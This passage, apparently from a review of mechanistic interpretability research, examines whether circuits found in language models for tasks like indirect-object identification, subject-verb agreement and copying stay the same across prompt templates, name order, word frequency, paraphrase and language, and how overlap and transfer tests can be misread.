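The redrawn prompts are a poor basis for comparison. For the base Llama model on IOI, circuits from redrawn prompts gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time, compared with 15% for circuits from new data sets. Redrawing and regenerating should produce roughly the same amount of sampling noise, so the gap probably comes from some other difference between the fixed data set, which came from an earlier paper, and the newly generated prompts.

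The new data sets are a better baseline because they show how much a circuit varies when only the names, places and other fillers change. Compared with that baseline, paraphrasing made almost no difference on IOI. It had no consistent effect on greater-than, where overlap was 0.10 lower in one Llama model and 0.34 higher in the other.

However, averaging can hide differences between prompts. Suppose a model uses one circuit for half the prompts in every data set and a second, disjoint circuit for the other half. Each data set then yields roughly the union of the two, and the Jaccard index between the circuits found on different data sets is close to 1. A researcher would have to analyse each kind of prompt separately to find the two circuits.

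In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard index was 1.00 for both redrawn prompts and new data sets, which shows that the circuit was stable across nouns. Every prompt was "The" followed by a noun, so the experiment did not test whether the circuit is also stable across templates.

The choice of method can matter as much as the data. On a single IOI data set, seven versions of the circuit-finding procedure produced different circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Their overlap with the most typical of the seven ranged from 0.07 to 1. Comparing wordings therefore requires keeping the scoring method and its settings fixed.

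### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and colleagues looked for circuits one prompt at a time. They used their own scoring method, CEAP, which starts from the same idea as EAP-IG. Both methods move the input in K small steps from a contrasting prompt ("The books on the table") to the original ("The book on the table"). At each step k they record the gradient gₖ of the output with respect to an activation. They differ in how they weight the steps:

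EAP-IG score = Σ gₖ × (total change in the activation) / K

CEAP score = Σ gₖ × (change in the activation during step k)

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and stays at 1 in the second. If the gradient is 3 in the first step and 1 in the second, EAP-IG gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. CEAP gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which matches the activation's effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues compared circuits from random subsets of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. Sampling noise is therefore less likely to explain differences that CEAP finds between templates.

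For the main experiment, they took 1,000 prompts per task, drawn from different templates, and followed these steps:

1. Score every connection separately for each prompt.
2. Choose a circuit size at which faithfulness is, on average, within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1.
3. Build a circuit of that size for each prompt and compute the Jaccard index for every pair.

On agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues also report that circuits depend on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. Their greater-than prompts all use one sentence frame, so any grouping there comes from the words and numbers that fill it, not from rewording.

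The frames in the agreement result differ in grammar as well as wording. In six of the 15, the subject comes right before the verb, as in "The authors said the teacher", where the next verb has to agree with "teacher", so the information about number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The author next to the teachers", and attention heads have to bring that information from earlier in the sentence. Different connections should therefore matter in the two cases, even if the model ignores superficial changes in wording.

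The experiment gives good evidence against a single circuit for everything called "agreement", but weaker evidence that rewording alone changes the circuit. The grammatical difference is still useful for an invariance test, because the rule of agreeing with the most recent noun works on all six frames where the subject comes last and can fail on others.

Wu and colleagues also describe an intervention that failed to transfer between prompts. They patched a circuit found on one prompt into the model's run on another to promote plural verbs, but the model became more likely to produce singular verbs. Relying on such a circuit to control the model would have made its behaviour worse.

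A circuit can score badly on a new wording without having failed. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's, so it becomes erratic when the full model barely distinguishes right from wrong answers. If the model's effect is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, faithfulness is 5, although the two differ by only 0.08. If the effects are 2.0 and 1.6, faithfulness is a good 0.8, even though the difference is larger, at 0.4.

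On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had a faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal, but larger circuits for the same prompt were off by as much as 80. The worst faithfulness ratios tended to occur on prompts where the full model's effect was weakest, and the plain difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Reporting that difference alongside the ratio would help separate real failures from unstable ratios.

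### Would sparser models use one circuit?

A model with fewer connections might have to reuse the same circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on models that another team had trained on code with most of the weights forced to zero. One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The other was to predict what should follow "else" and "elif" in Python.

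The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but on the quotation-mark task, overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount. The sparser models may have used the same few components for many unrelated purposes, without merging their template-specific circuits into one. Measurements of overlap between templates therefore need the overlap between unrelated tasks as a baseline.

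### Name order in IOI

The first detailed study of the IOI circuit on altered prompts had more encouraging results. Nainani and colleagues found that the model still used all the original heads on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts described earlier. However, the unaltered circuit favoured the right name too strongly because it lacked connections from the repeated "Mary".

Restoring those connections largely fixed the problem. On DoubleIO, Nainani and colleagues added ten connections from the second "Mary" to the original 110, and faithfulness went from 1.29 to 0.77. On TripleIO, adding 20 connections brought it from 2.59 to 0.78. They built the new circuits by adding to the old one, so the connections were certain to overlap heavily. There is stronger evidence that the model reuses the same heads, because a separate round of patching on the new prompts identified them again.

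The heads' attention also suggests why the model still prefers the right name, though less strongly, when the stated algorithm gives no answer. S-Inhibition head 8.6 divided its attention between the two names, but S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mainly to "John", which would help to suppress the wrong name.

Nainani and colleagues also noticed that both the model and the new circuit did better when the right name came first. They traced part of this to head 2.2, which often attended much more to whichever name appeared first. Averaging over the two name orders had hidden the difference.

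Franco and colleagues studied name order systematically. They combined both orders with 15 wordings in a crossed design, meaning that each order appears with each wording, so they could separate the two effects. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit from a single run of the model, without patching or a contrasting prompt. It works backwards from the output:

1. Find the components that directly affect the score of the right answer.
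2. For each attention head among them, split the outputs of earlier components into separate directions that the head can respond to. A component's output along one of these directions is a signal.
3. Remove the most influential signals one by one until the head no longer attends strongly to the word in question. The removed signals are the ones that caused the attention.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

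The resulting circuit records which components communicate and along which directions. Franco and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of circuits and grouped similar ones. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, and neither was clearly subdivided by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more clusters, which were small and followed the wording.

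In GPT-2 small, head 9.9, a Name Mover head, takes part in both clusters, but the signals it receives point in partly opposite directions. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to select her name. In ABBA prompts the correct name comes first, so this cue would select the wrong one. The head instead receives more general signals about parallel structure. Comparing only which components take part would miss this difference.

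The descriptions of these signals are tentative. A language model wrote them from passages that activate each signal strongly, and in an automated check, 63% of the descriptions for GPT-2 small distinguished such passages from random ones. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions, because Franco and colleagues used the circuits to calculate the distances.

Changing "Jack and Kelly" to "Kelly and Jack" affects the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small more than replacing the whole sentence frame does, even though the two orders are practically the same to a human reader. In Pythia-160M, the frame matters more. A researcher who tested GPT-2 small on 15 wordings, all in ABBA order, might conclude that its circuit is invariant, but the same wordings would be a demanding test for Pythia-160M. Human intuition about which changes are trivial is therefore a poor guide to choosing environments, and a partition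 that works for one model may not work for another.

### Separating what paraphrase changes

Another approach is to look for the part of an activation that paraphrasing doesn't change. *Invariant Features in Language Models* does this for nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. It uses 1,400 groups of sentences, each containing one original sentence, 20 paraphrases, ten sentences that alter a detail and ten that change the topic. For example, altering a detail in "What is the official language of France?" gives "What is the national currency of France?"

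For each group and layer, the method records how the activation at the last token moves when a variant replaces the original. It then searches for directions v that maximise

(average squared movement along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared movement along v under paraphrase)

If the average squared movement along a direction is 8 when the meaning changes and 0.5 when the text is paraphrased, the ratio is 16, and the direction is a good candidate for the stable part. The method keeps the directions with the highest ratios and treats the rest of the activation as a remainder.

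Half the variants in each group were used to find the directions, and the other half to test them. The test replaced either the stable part or the remainder with its value from another sentence, called the donor, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The table gives the range of this change across the nine models in KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical.

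| Part replaced | Donor is a paraphrase | Donor has a changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stable part | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Remainder | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

The donors in the table come from the same group as the original sentence. When the stable part came from another group, the divergence rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. These effects held for sentences that the method had not used to choose the directions.

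However, replacing the remainder with that of a paraphrase changed the predictions about three times as much as replacing the stable part did. In all nine models, paraphrases had a slightly larger effect on this test than sentences with a changed meaning, possibly because a sentence with an altered detail often keeps the original frame, while a paraphrase changes it. The paper suggests that the remainder contains both surface form and some leftover meaning. An explanation based on the stable part alone would omit information the model uses to predict the next word.

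The stable part is also local, because the method finds a new set of directions for each group. The result shows that part of the activation for a given sentence remains stable under rewording and affects the output, but it doesn't provide one direction for "France" or "official language" that works in every context. The circuits could still change from one wording to another, since different connections could produce similar activations at the last token.

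### One circuit per task or one per family of prompts

Wu and colleagues argue that template dependence may make it impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task. People can phrase a task in endless ways, so no one can check every template, and the model may use another circuit on an untested one. They also argue that interventions based on known templates can't guarantee reliable behaviour on new ones. They see the dependence as a shortcoming of the models, because a person could solve all the versions with one algorithm.

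Franco and colleagues instead treat each prompt as the unit of explanation. They trace a circuit for each prompt, group the circuits, and represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in the group. Their explanation of IOI in GPT-2 small then consists of one account for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. With this method, researchers can also use the model's own behaviour to decide how to partition the prompts.

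Endless templates might still use only a few circuits, so the number of possible templates doesn't settle which view is right. Wu and colleagues' own 15 agreement frames fell into two groups, and so did Franco and colleagues' 30 combinations of wording and name order in GPT-2 small. If new templates keep falling into existing groups, a short list of circuits could cover a task well. The results for Pythia-160M are less promising because its clusters followed the wording, so new wordings might keep adding clusters.

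A transfer test could help decide between the two views. After finding the groups, a researcher would write new frames, predict each frame's group, and check whether that group's representative circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Wu and colleagues say there is still no principled way to make such predictions. Under either view, two circuits with different connections could also carry out the same mechanism.

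Wu and colleagues propose redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would help a researcher predict where an intervention is likely to work, but it would also make "one circuit per task" true by definition. For that claim to be testable, the researcher would have to fix the task's boundaries before looking at the circuits.

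## If the circuit differs between environments, has the mechanism changed?

Two circuits can share few connections and still perform the same computation, so low overlap between circuits from different environments is weak evidence that the mechanism has changed. Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look specialised for their environments but work about equally well in the others.

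### How one mechanism can yield several circuits

Neural networks often have redundant pathways. Suppose two connections, a and b, both carry the subject's number to the heads that choose the verb, and either one is enough. ACDC, a common search method, tries removing connections one at a time and discards each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold, here 0.020.

On one sample of prompts, removing connection a changes the output by 0.019, so ACDC discards it. Connection b is then the only route left, so ACDC has to keep it. On a second sample, removing connection a changes the output by 0.021, so ACDC keeps it and discards connection b. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0, although they come from the same model and the measured effect of removing connection a differed by only 0.002.

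This result occurs because the model has two routes that can each do the task, the algorithm keeps only one, and sampling noise determines which. A new environment can change which route the algorithm keeps, just as a new sample can. Before interpreting a difference between environments, a researcher therefore needs to know how much circuits differ when the environment stays the same.

### A copying task in which only word frequency changes

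Makou and colleagues measured both kinds of difference. In their copying task, each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten distractor words and then the first five words again. The correct answer is the target word, whether the words are common or rare.

They built four frequency bands of 703 words each, matched for word length. A control condition mixed words from all four bands, weighted by how often they occur in the models' training text. The procedure was:

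1. For each of the five conditions, draw words and build 1,500 prompts.
2. Run ACDC on 1,050 of the prompts to extract a circuit, using the same threshold in every condition.
3. Repeat the extraction twice with newly drawn words and prompts.
4. Do all of this for five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

This produced 75 circuits. The table gives the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from the same band and from different bands.

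| Model | Same band | Different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlap by 0.366, and two circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385. Without the second figure, the first would look like strong evidence of separate circuits. Nearly all of the difference is present without any change of environment, so the baseline for comparing environments should be the overlap between repeated extractions within one environment, rather than 1. The remaining gap is small but statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does slightly affect which connections ACDC selects.

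Repeated extractions measure only the sources of noise that the researcher allows to vary. Makou and colleagues drew new words and prompts each time. Rerunning the search on the same prompts would have left out sampling noise and could have made the gap between bands look more important than it is. They recommend at least three extractions per environment, and five for models with a billion or more parameters.

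### The transfer matrix

Makou and colleagues ran every circuit on held-out prompts from all five conditions to find out whether the structural differences matter. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each source condition and a column for each test condition. If circuits are specialised, accuracy should be high on the diagonal, where the two conditions match, and low elsewhere.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others. The difference was 2 or 3 percentage points in every model. Circuits also transferred almost perfectly between repeated extractions from the same band, even when they shared few connections.

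However, these averages hide an asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92% on higher-frequency words, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands scored only 72% on lower-frequency words. The full model does well on both, so the lower score is a substantial failure of transfer. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since the low-frequency circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the high-frequency ones. Comparing circuits of equal size would test that explanation.

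They also examined which connections were responsible for performance. The connections that ACDC selected in all five conditions form what they call the universal core. They added the connections that were unique to one band and measured how much accuracy improved:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the connections' own band)

A transfer efficiency near 1 means the added connections help on all bands, and one near 0 means they help only on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 0.756 on the connections' own band and 0.733 elsewhere, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The lowest transfer efficiency was 0.81, in Pythia-70M. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by no more than 0.03. The supposedly band-specific connections were also unstable, as 87% to 93% of them appeared in only one of three extractions.

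The universal core alone achieved 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But the connections that ACDC selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the four models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Makou and colleagues exclude Pythia-70M from this figure because even the full model gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right.

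These results are direct evidence of redundancy. In Pythia-1.4B, adding either connections unique to one band or connections shared by three or four conditions brings the universal core close to full performance, and these two sets do not overlap.

The band-specific connections did have a small advantage on their own band, of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Makou and colleagues suspect that this comes from their method of switching off connections, which substitutes values from a contrasting prompt. When they used zeros instead, the advantage disappeared in Pythia-160M, where the gain was 0.127 both on the connections' own band and elsewhere. In the three largest models, though, adding the connections barely helped on any band when zeros were used, so this check can't rule out a slight specialisation there.

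### Keeping connections or whole components

The transfer matrix is informative only if the evaluated circuit excludes the connections that the search discarded. Suppose a head has 300 outgoing connections, or edges, and ACDC selects five. An edge-level evaluation keeps only those five, but a source-level evaluation keeps all 300 because the head supplies at least one selected edge.

Switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation inflated the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's universal core from 0.12 to about 0.97. The inflation was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 0.22. Under source-level evaluation, two circuits that share most of their components can appear interchangeable even if neither circuit's selected connections work in the other's environment. Studies that compare circuits as lists of heads often have this problem.

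### Could the test have found a real difference?

Makou and colleagues also tested the bands without the extracted circuits. They ran the full model on a prompt from one band, replaced its activation at the last position with the activation from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The average rate when the two prompts came from different bands was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate when they came from the same band.

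The same replacement in the first three layers never transferred the answer, so the procedure doesn't succeed automatically. But the replacement worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the activation may already contain the finished answer. The result is good evidence that the model stores answers in the same form for common and rare words, but weaker evidence that it finds them in the same way.

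To check that their method can detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, switching off attention heads disrupted copying and switching off feed-forward blocks disrupted the memorised answers, which confirmed that these models used different components for the two rules.

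Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions under one rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06. The method can therefore detect a difference this large, but it could still miss subtler differences in ordinary language models.

The main result also held for subject-verb agreement. Makou and colleagues extracted another 75 circuits, using prompts in which a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. They varied the frequency of the nouns and kept the sentence frame fixed. Across three frequency bands matched for word length, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated extractions did, and transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99. The connections common to most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in all five models.

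The asymmetry did not carry over to agreement. In four of the five models, transfer was better from high-frequency to low-frequency words, and low-frequency circuits were no longer consistently larger. This fits the explanation based on circuit size. Makou and colleagues did not repeat the activation replacements or the source-level comparison, so there is less evidence for this task.

This work also could not detect differences in the position at which the model uses a connection, because ACDC makes one decision per connection for all positions in the prompt. If the model used a connection at one position for common words and at another for rare words, the circuits would look the same and transfer well.

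### One task can have several faithful circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) deliberately searches for alternative circuits by penalizing overlap, so that each run favours connections that earlier runs didn't use. On IOI, the search found two subnetworks that both answered every prompt correctly but overlapped by only 4.1%. It also found a subnetwork of just three connections, none of which was individually indispensable. The paper attributes such results to superposition, in which a network represents many features in overlapping patterns of activation.

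Ordinary search methods don't try to avoid earlier solutions, so they will usually return circuits that overlap more than these do. The result still undermines the inference that low overlap means different mechanisms, since both subnetworks perform the same task on the same prompts.

One response is to extract many circuits and keep only what they share. *CIRCUS* varies the pruning threshold and keeps only the connections that appear at every setting. The resulting circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of all the circuits and retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence. Keeping only what every circuit shares worked much less well for Makou and colleagues, whose universal core lost most of its accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. They varied the prompts as well as the conditions, so redundant routes could replace one another between extractions. When that can happen, it is safer to keep whatever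 appears in a majority of the circuits.

### High overlap can mislead too

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. The two models' groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes about as little as random selections, but their ten top-ranked attention heads overlapped much more.

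Part of that agreement came from how the software broke ties. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among heads with equal scores, the overlap fell sharply. Suppose the same 40 heads tie for first place in two models, and the software always takes the ten lowest-numbered heads. The two lists then match perfectly, even though those ten scored no higher than the other 30.

Sheng and Fu also show how to check whether a structural difference matters. The circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components missing from the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these extra components from a sparse model made it worse at the combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on the individual rules, so the structural difference did correspond to a difference in function.

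Another problem is that circuits from different environments may share components that the model uses for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) propose that a circuit should have mostly the same parts across examples of a task (consistency) and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks (specificity). They studied six tasks in five models, using two scoring methods.

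For each example, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. Consistency was the share of each example's selection that belonged to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by removing circuits:

specificity gap = (drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed) − (average drop when another task's circuit is removed)

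Circuits found with EAP-IG and made of whole components had a median consistency of 88.6%. But their average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits made of individual neurons (the units inside feed-forward blocks) were much more specific, but their median consistency was 3.9%.

The scoring method also had a large effect. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

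A comparison between environments therefore needs both baselines, one from repeated extractions and one from unrelated tasks, with the same method used throughout. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the second baseline to study prompts that ask a model to rate text. Rewording the instruction and also renaming labels, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:", reduced overlap by 10 to 25 percentage points more than rewording alone. In the worst case, the overlap with the original circuit was about as low as the overlap between different tasks.

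### Do templates change the mechanism?

The copying results may not conflict with the finding that different templates trigger different circuits, because the studies changed different things and used different tests.

| Study | What varied | How circuits were found | Transfer between environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues | Word frequency, with a fixed frame | ACDC, one circuit per set of prompts, repeated three times | Full matrix, mostly successful |
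| Wu and colleagues | Sentence frame | CEAP, one circuit per prompt | One reported failure, no matrix |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | ACC++, one circuit per prompt | Not tested |
| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or subject matter | EAP-IG, one circuit per variant | 136 pairs, mixed results |

Wu and colleagues' two groups of agreement templates probably depend on different connections. Extraction noise alone is unlikely to explain the split between them, which was far sharper than the gap between frequency bands (never more than 0.032). CEAP also scores every connection in the intact model, so unlike ACDC, it doesn't have to discard one of two redundant routes. Franco and colleagues found separate families of IOI circuits whether they compared components or connections.

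Whether different connections amount to a different mechanism is a further question, and overlap is a poor guide to the answer. Rai and colleagues measured both overlap and transfer for pairs of variants of the same task:

| Result | Number of pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

An overlap of about 0.55 is equally typical of circuit pairs that transfer fully and pairs that transfer in only one direction. Overlap can still be informative when environments differ by degree. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for retrieving objects from different positions in a list overlapped less as the positions moved further apart, and transfer between them also weakened.

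Transfer also depends on the task. All nine pairs of copying variants transferred in both directions, which agrees with the results of Makou and colleagues, but only three of 21 IOI pairs did. Copying may therefore be an unusually favourable case, and its stability across word frequencies doesn't show that IOI or agreement circuits would be stable across templates. The agreement replication doesn't show this either, because it used a single frame.

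A transfer matrix across templates, evaluated edge by edge, would help to separate the two readings. For the 15 agreement frames of Wu and colleagues, a researcher could:

1. Extract at least three circuits of equal size for each frame, using new nouns each time.
2. Run all 45 circuits on held-out prompts from every frame, keeping only the selected connections.
3. Compare transfer between frames with transfer between repeated extractions from the same frame.

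If the circuits differ only because several sets of connections can do the same job, accuracy should be about equally high throughout the matrix. If the two groups of templates require different computations, circuits should work within their own group and fail in the other. If only one group's circuit works in both groups, that would suggest it includes what the other group requires, plus something more.

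No published study appears to have run this test in full. Rai and colleagues come closest, but some of their variants change the number of people in the sentence or replace names with letters, so their totals don't isolate the effect of the sentence frame. Their noise estimate also leaves out repeated extractions, so some of the failures they count could come from chance differences between circuits.

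The model could apply the same rule, matching the verb to the subject's number, through different heads in each group, so even a clear split between the groups would not show that it uses two algorithms. Exchanging activations between the groups would help test this. If a value for "plural" taken from one group has the right effect in the other, the two circuits share at least that intermediate step. A circuit that works on a new template in the transfer matrix, where it is run alone, may also be a backup that the full model doesn't normally use on that template.

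## Can languages serve as environments?

Translating a prompt preserves its meaning but changes nearly everything else about it. The Chinese version of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a snack to" shares no words or script with the English one, but the right answer is still Mary. So an explanation that depends on particular English words should fail in Chinese, while one that depends on who gave the snack should still hold.

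Translation also preserves some surface cues. Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and the two names come in the same order in all four versions. On ABBA prompts, where the right name comes first, picking the first name works in every language, so comparing languages can't rule out that the model does this. A researcher also has to vary name order within each language, as Franco and colleagues did.

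### What else changes with the language

A model's tokeniser splits words differently in different languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with a tokeniser built from equal amounts of text in each. The tokeniser still broke many Arabic words into small fragments, and the models used their first few layers to reassemble them. A difference between Arabic and English in those layers may therefore come from tokenisation rather than the task. For their study of verb agreement, Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token. This makes the languages easier to compare but limits the results to verbs that a tokeniser splits that way.

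Models are also trained on far more text in some languages than in others, and they make more mistakes in the languages with less text. Researchers often respond by discarding wrong answers. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) kept only the maths problems that a model solved in all six of their languages. That left 202 of the 250 problems for one Qwen model but 60 for a Llama model. This method selects problems by the model's output, and those that remain are probably easy ones, on which languages may be most likely to agree.

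Grammar can change the task. English verbs have a past tense form and Chinese verbs don't, so completing "Now I visit. Yesterday I also" requires inflection in English but only copying in Chinese. A difference between the English and Chinese circuits is therefore not evidence against either explanation.

Translations can also introduce unintended differences. In the Spanish prompts of Franco and colleagues, the phrase "le dio una bebida a" (gave a drink to) contains the pronoun "le", which marks the indirect object before the name appears. The prompts in the other three languages have no such word. The French verb form "sont allés" (went) fits two men or a mixed pair, but two women would need "allées".

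Languages may be less independent than they look. If a multilingual model converts every language into a common format, a head in its middle layers receives much the same input whatever the language. Testing that head in ten languages then adds little to testing it in one, and a cue that survives the conversion will be present in all ten.

### Long's triangulation rule

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a rule for deciding whether to accept a circuit as an explanation across languages. The main example is translation into French, where a writer can use a masculine form, a feminine form or an inclusive one such as the pronoun "iel". The task score, M, is the log-odds that the model prefers an inclusive form at the first word where French has to commit to a gender. The rule works as follows:

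1. Build a reference family, which is a set of inputs that share a stated property. Here the property is the content of the sentence together with the required gender, and the family contains the same sentence in English, German and Spanish. Changing "he" to "she" changes the property, so the new sentence belongs to a different family.
2. Find a circuit separately in each language. Long calls the set of circuits a mechanism class. They needn't share any components, and the class can include learned maps that convert activations from one language's circuit into the format of another's.
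3. Test necessity by ablating the circuit, which means switching it off. M must fall by at least a set amount.
4. Test sufficiency by patching in the circuit's activations from an input with a different required gender, possibly in another language. M must move in the predicted direction by at least a set amount, and the converted activations must stay within a set distance of those they replace.
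5. Test stability by patching from an input in another language that has the same property. M must barely change.
6. Control for surface cues by patching a different circuit, one that encodes only the language or script. Again, M must barely change.
7. For each language, compute the share of these interventions that gave the predicted result. Accept the mechanism class only if the lowest share reaches a threshold, η.
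8. Set η using placebo circuits, which are either random or optimised to predict surface cues, so that only a small chosen fraction of them would pass.

Taking the minimum prevents good results in some languages from hiding a failure in another. If the shares are 0.95 in English, 0.90 in German and 0.60 in Spanish, the average of 0.82 would pass a threshold of 0.8, but the minimum of 0.60 would fail.

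Each language's share still averages over four kinds of test. Suppose the interventions are split equally among the four, and a circuit passes every test of necessity, stability and surface cues but fails every test of sufficiency. Its share is 0.75 in every language, so it passes if η is 0.7. Even a circuit that has no effect on the output can score 0.5, because patching it never disturbs M. The placebos should push η above 0.5, but it would be safer to report the four pass rates separately and set a minimum for each.

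Long presents a protocol and a list of expected outcomes, but no experimental results. The protocol names the models, three translation datasets and four existing methods for comparison. Until someone runs it, nobody knows how many published circuits would pass or how often the rule would reject a correct explanation.

The rule has also changed over time. An earlier abstract, *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, required the distribution of the task score, given the circuit's internal states, to be the same in every language. This is close to the condition in invariant causal prediction. The later version replaces it with the stability tests, which rely on interventions.

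The test depends heavily on whether the members of a reference family share the property. As a check, Long recommends swapping a name or changing the meaning in some translations and confirming that the rule then rejects the circuit. Long also warns against judging the translations with a language model related to the one under study, because the two may make the same mistakes.

### A learned map can create the agreement

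Steps 4 and 5 may need a learned map because the circuits in two languages can use different heads and token positions. But a flexible map can make unrelated circuits appear to agree. Suppose the German circuit's activations contain the required gender in a form that the model never uses. A map trained on matched German and English sentences could learn to convert it to the form that the English circuit uses. Patching would then have the predicted effect on M, even though the German circuit does not affect the model's German behaviour.

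In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study maps between a network and a proposed algorithm, where a patch succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. They prove that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In an experiment on IOI, their maps reached 100% success in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The problem doesn't arise in this form if the maps have to be linear.

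A similar problem appears when researchers join two networks with a learned layer. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, fed a late layer of one image classifier into a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the learned layer found representations that differed from those the second network expected but happened to give similar results.

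Long's protocol offers some protection against this. Its best safeguard is the use of placebo circuits, provided that each one gets its own map, trained in the same way. If flexible maps make the placebos succeed as well, η will rise and the real circuit will lose its apparent advantage. The protocol also requires the researcher to test each map on sentences that it wasn't trained on, but a map that has learned to read and rewrite gender will pass this test too. The limit on distance doesn't help much either, since the map can produce an ordinary English activation.

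Researchers can also restrict the map and then test it on something new. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues did both in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), using models that were each trained on a single language. For each pair of languages, they trained three kinds of map on 80% of about 5,000 pairs of translated sentences. The most restricted kind was a rotation (possibly with a reflection), which preserves all distances and angles. The table shows each map's average squared error and how often its output was closest to the correct translation among the test sentences.

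| Map | Correct translation found | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Linear map with an added constant | 81.4% | 0.44 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 |

The flexible maps came closer to the target activations on average but were worse at identifying the right sentence, so a low error is a poor reason to prefer them.

Zhou and colleagues then reused the rotations, without retraining, on prompts such as "The capital of France is". They took the English model's activation for one country, rotated it, and patched it into another model processing a prompt about a different country. In five target languages, this raised the probability of the first country's capital in 66% to 85% of cases. Patching within a single model raised it in 76% to 98% of cases, and patching in random activations with matching statistics raised it in about half. Unrotated English activations did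 worse than random ones.

This is good evidence that the rotation carries facts, because it was trained on whole sentences and not on this task. The test is lenient, though, since any rise in probability counts as a success. Zhou and colleagues also chose a separate starting layer for patching in each target language, to get the clearest results. With a fixed starting layer, the rotation from English to German still beat the random control on all seven kinds of fact they tried, and clearly did so on four.

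Zhou and colleagues found at most 0.1% English text in the other languages' training data, yet the models developed similar representations. The researchers suggest that languages share structure and describe the same world, so even separate training doesn't make the languages fully independent environments.

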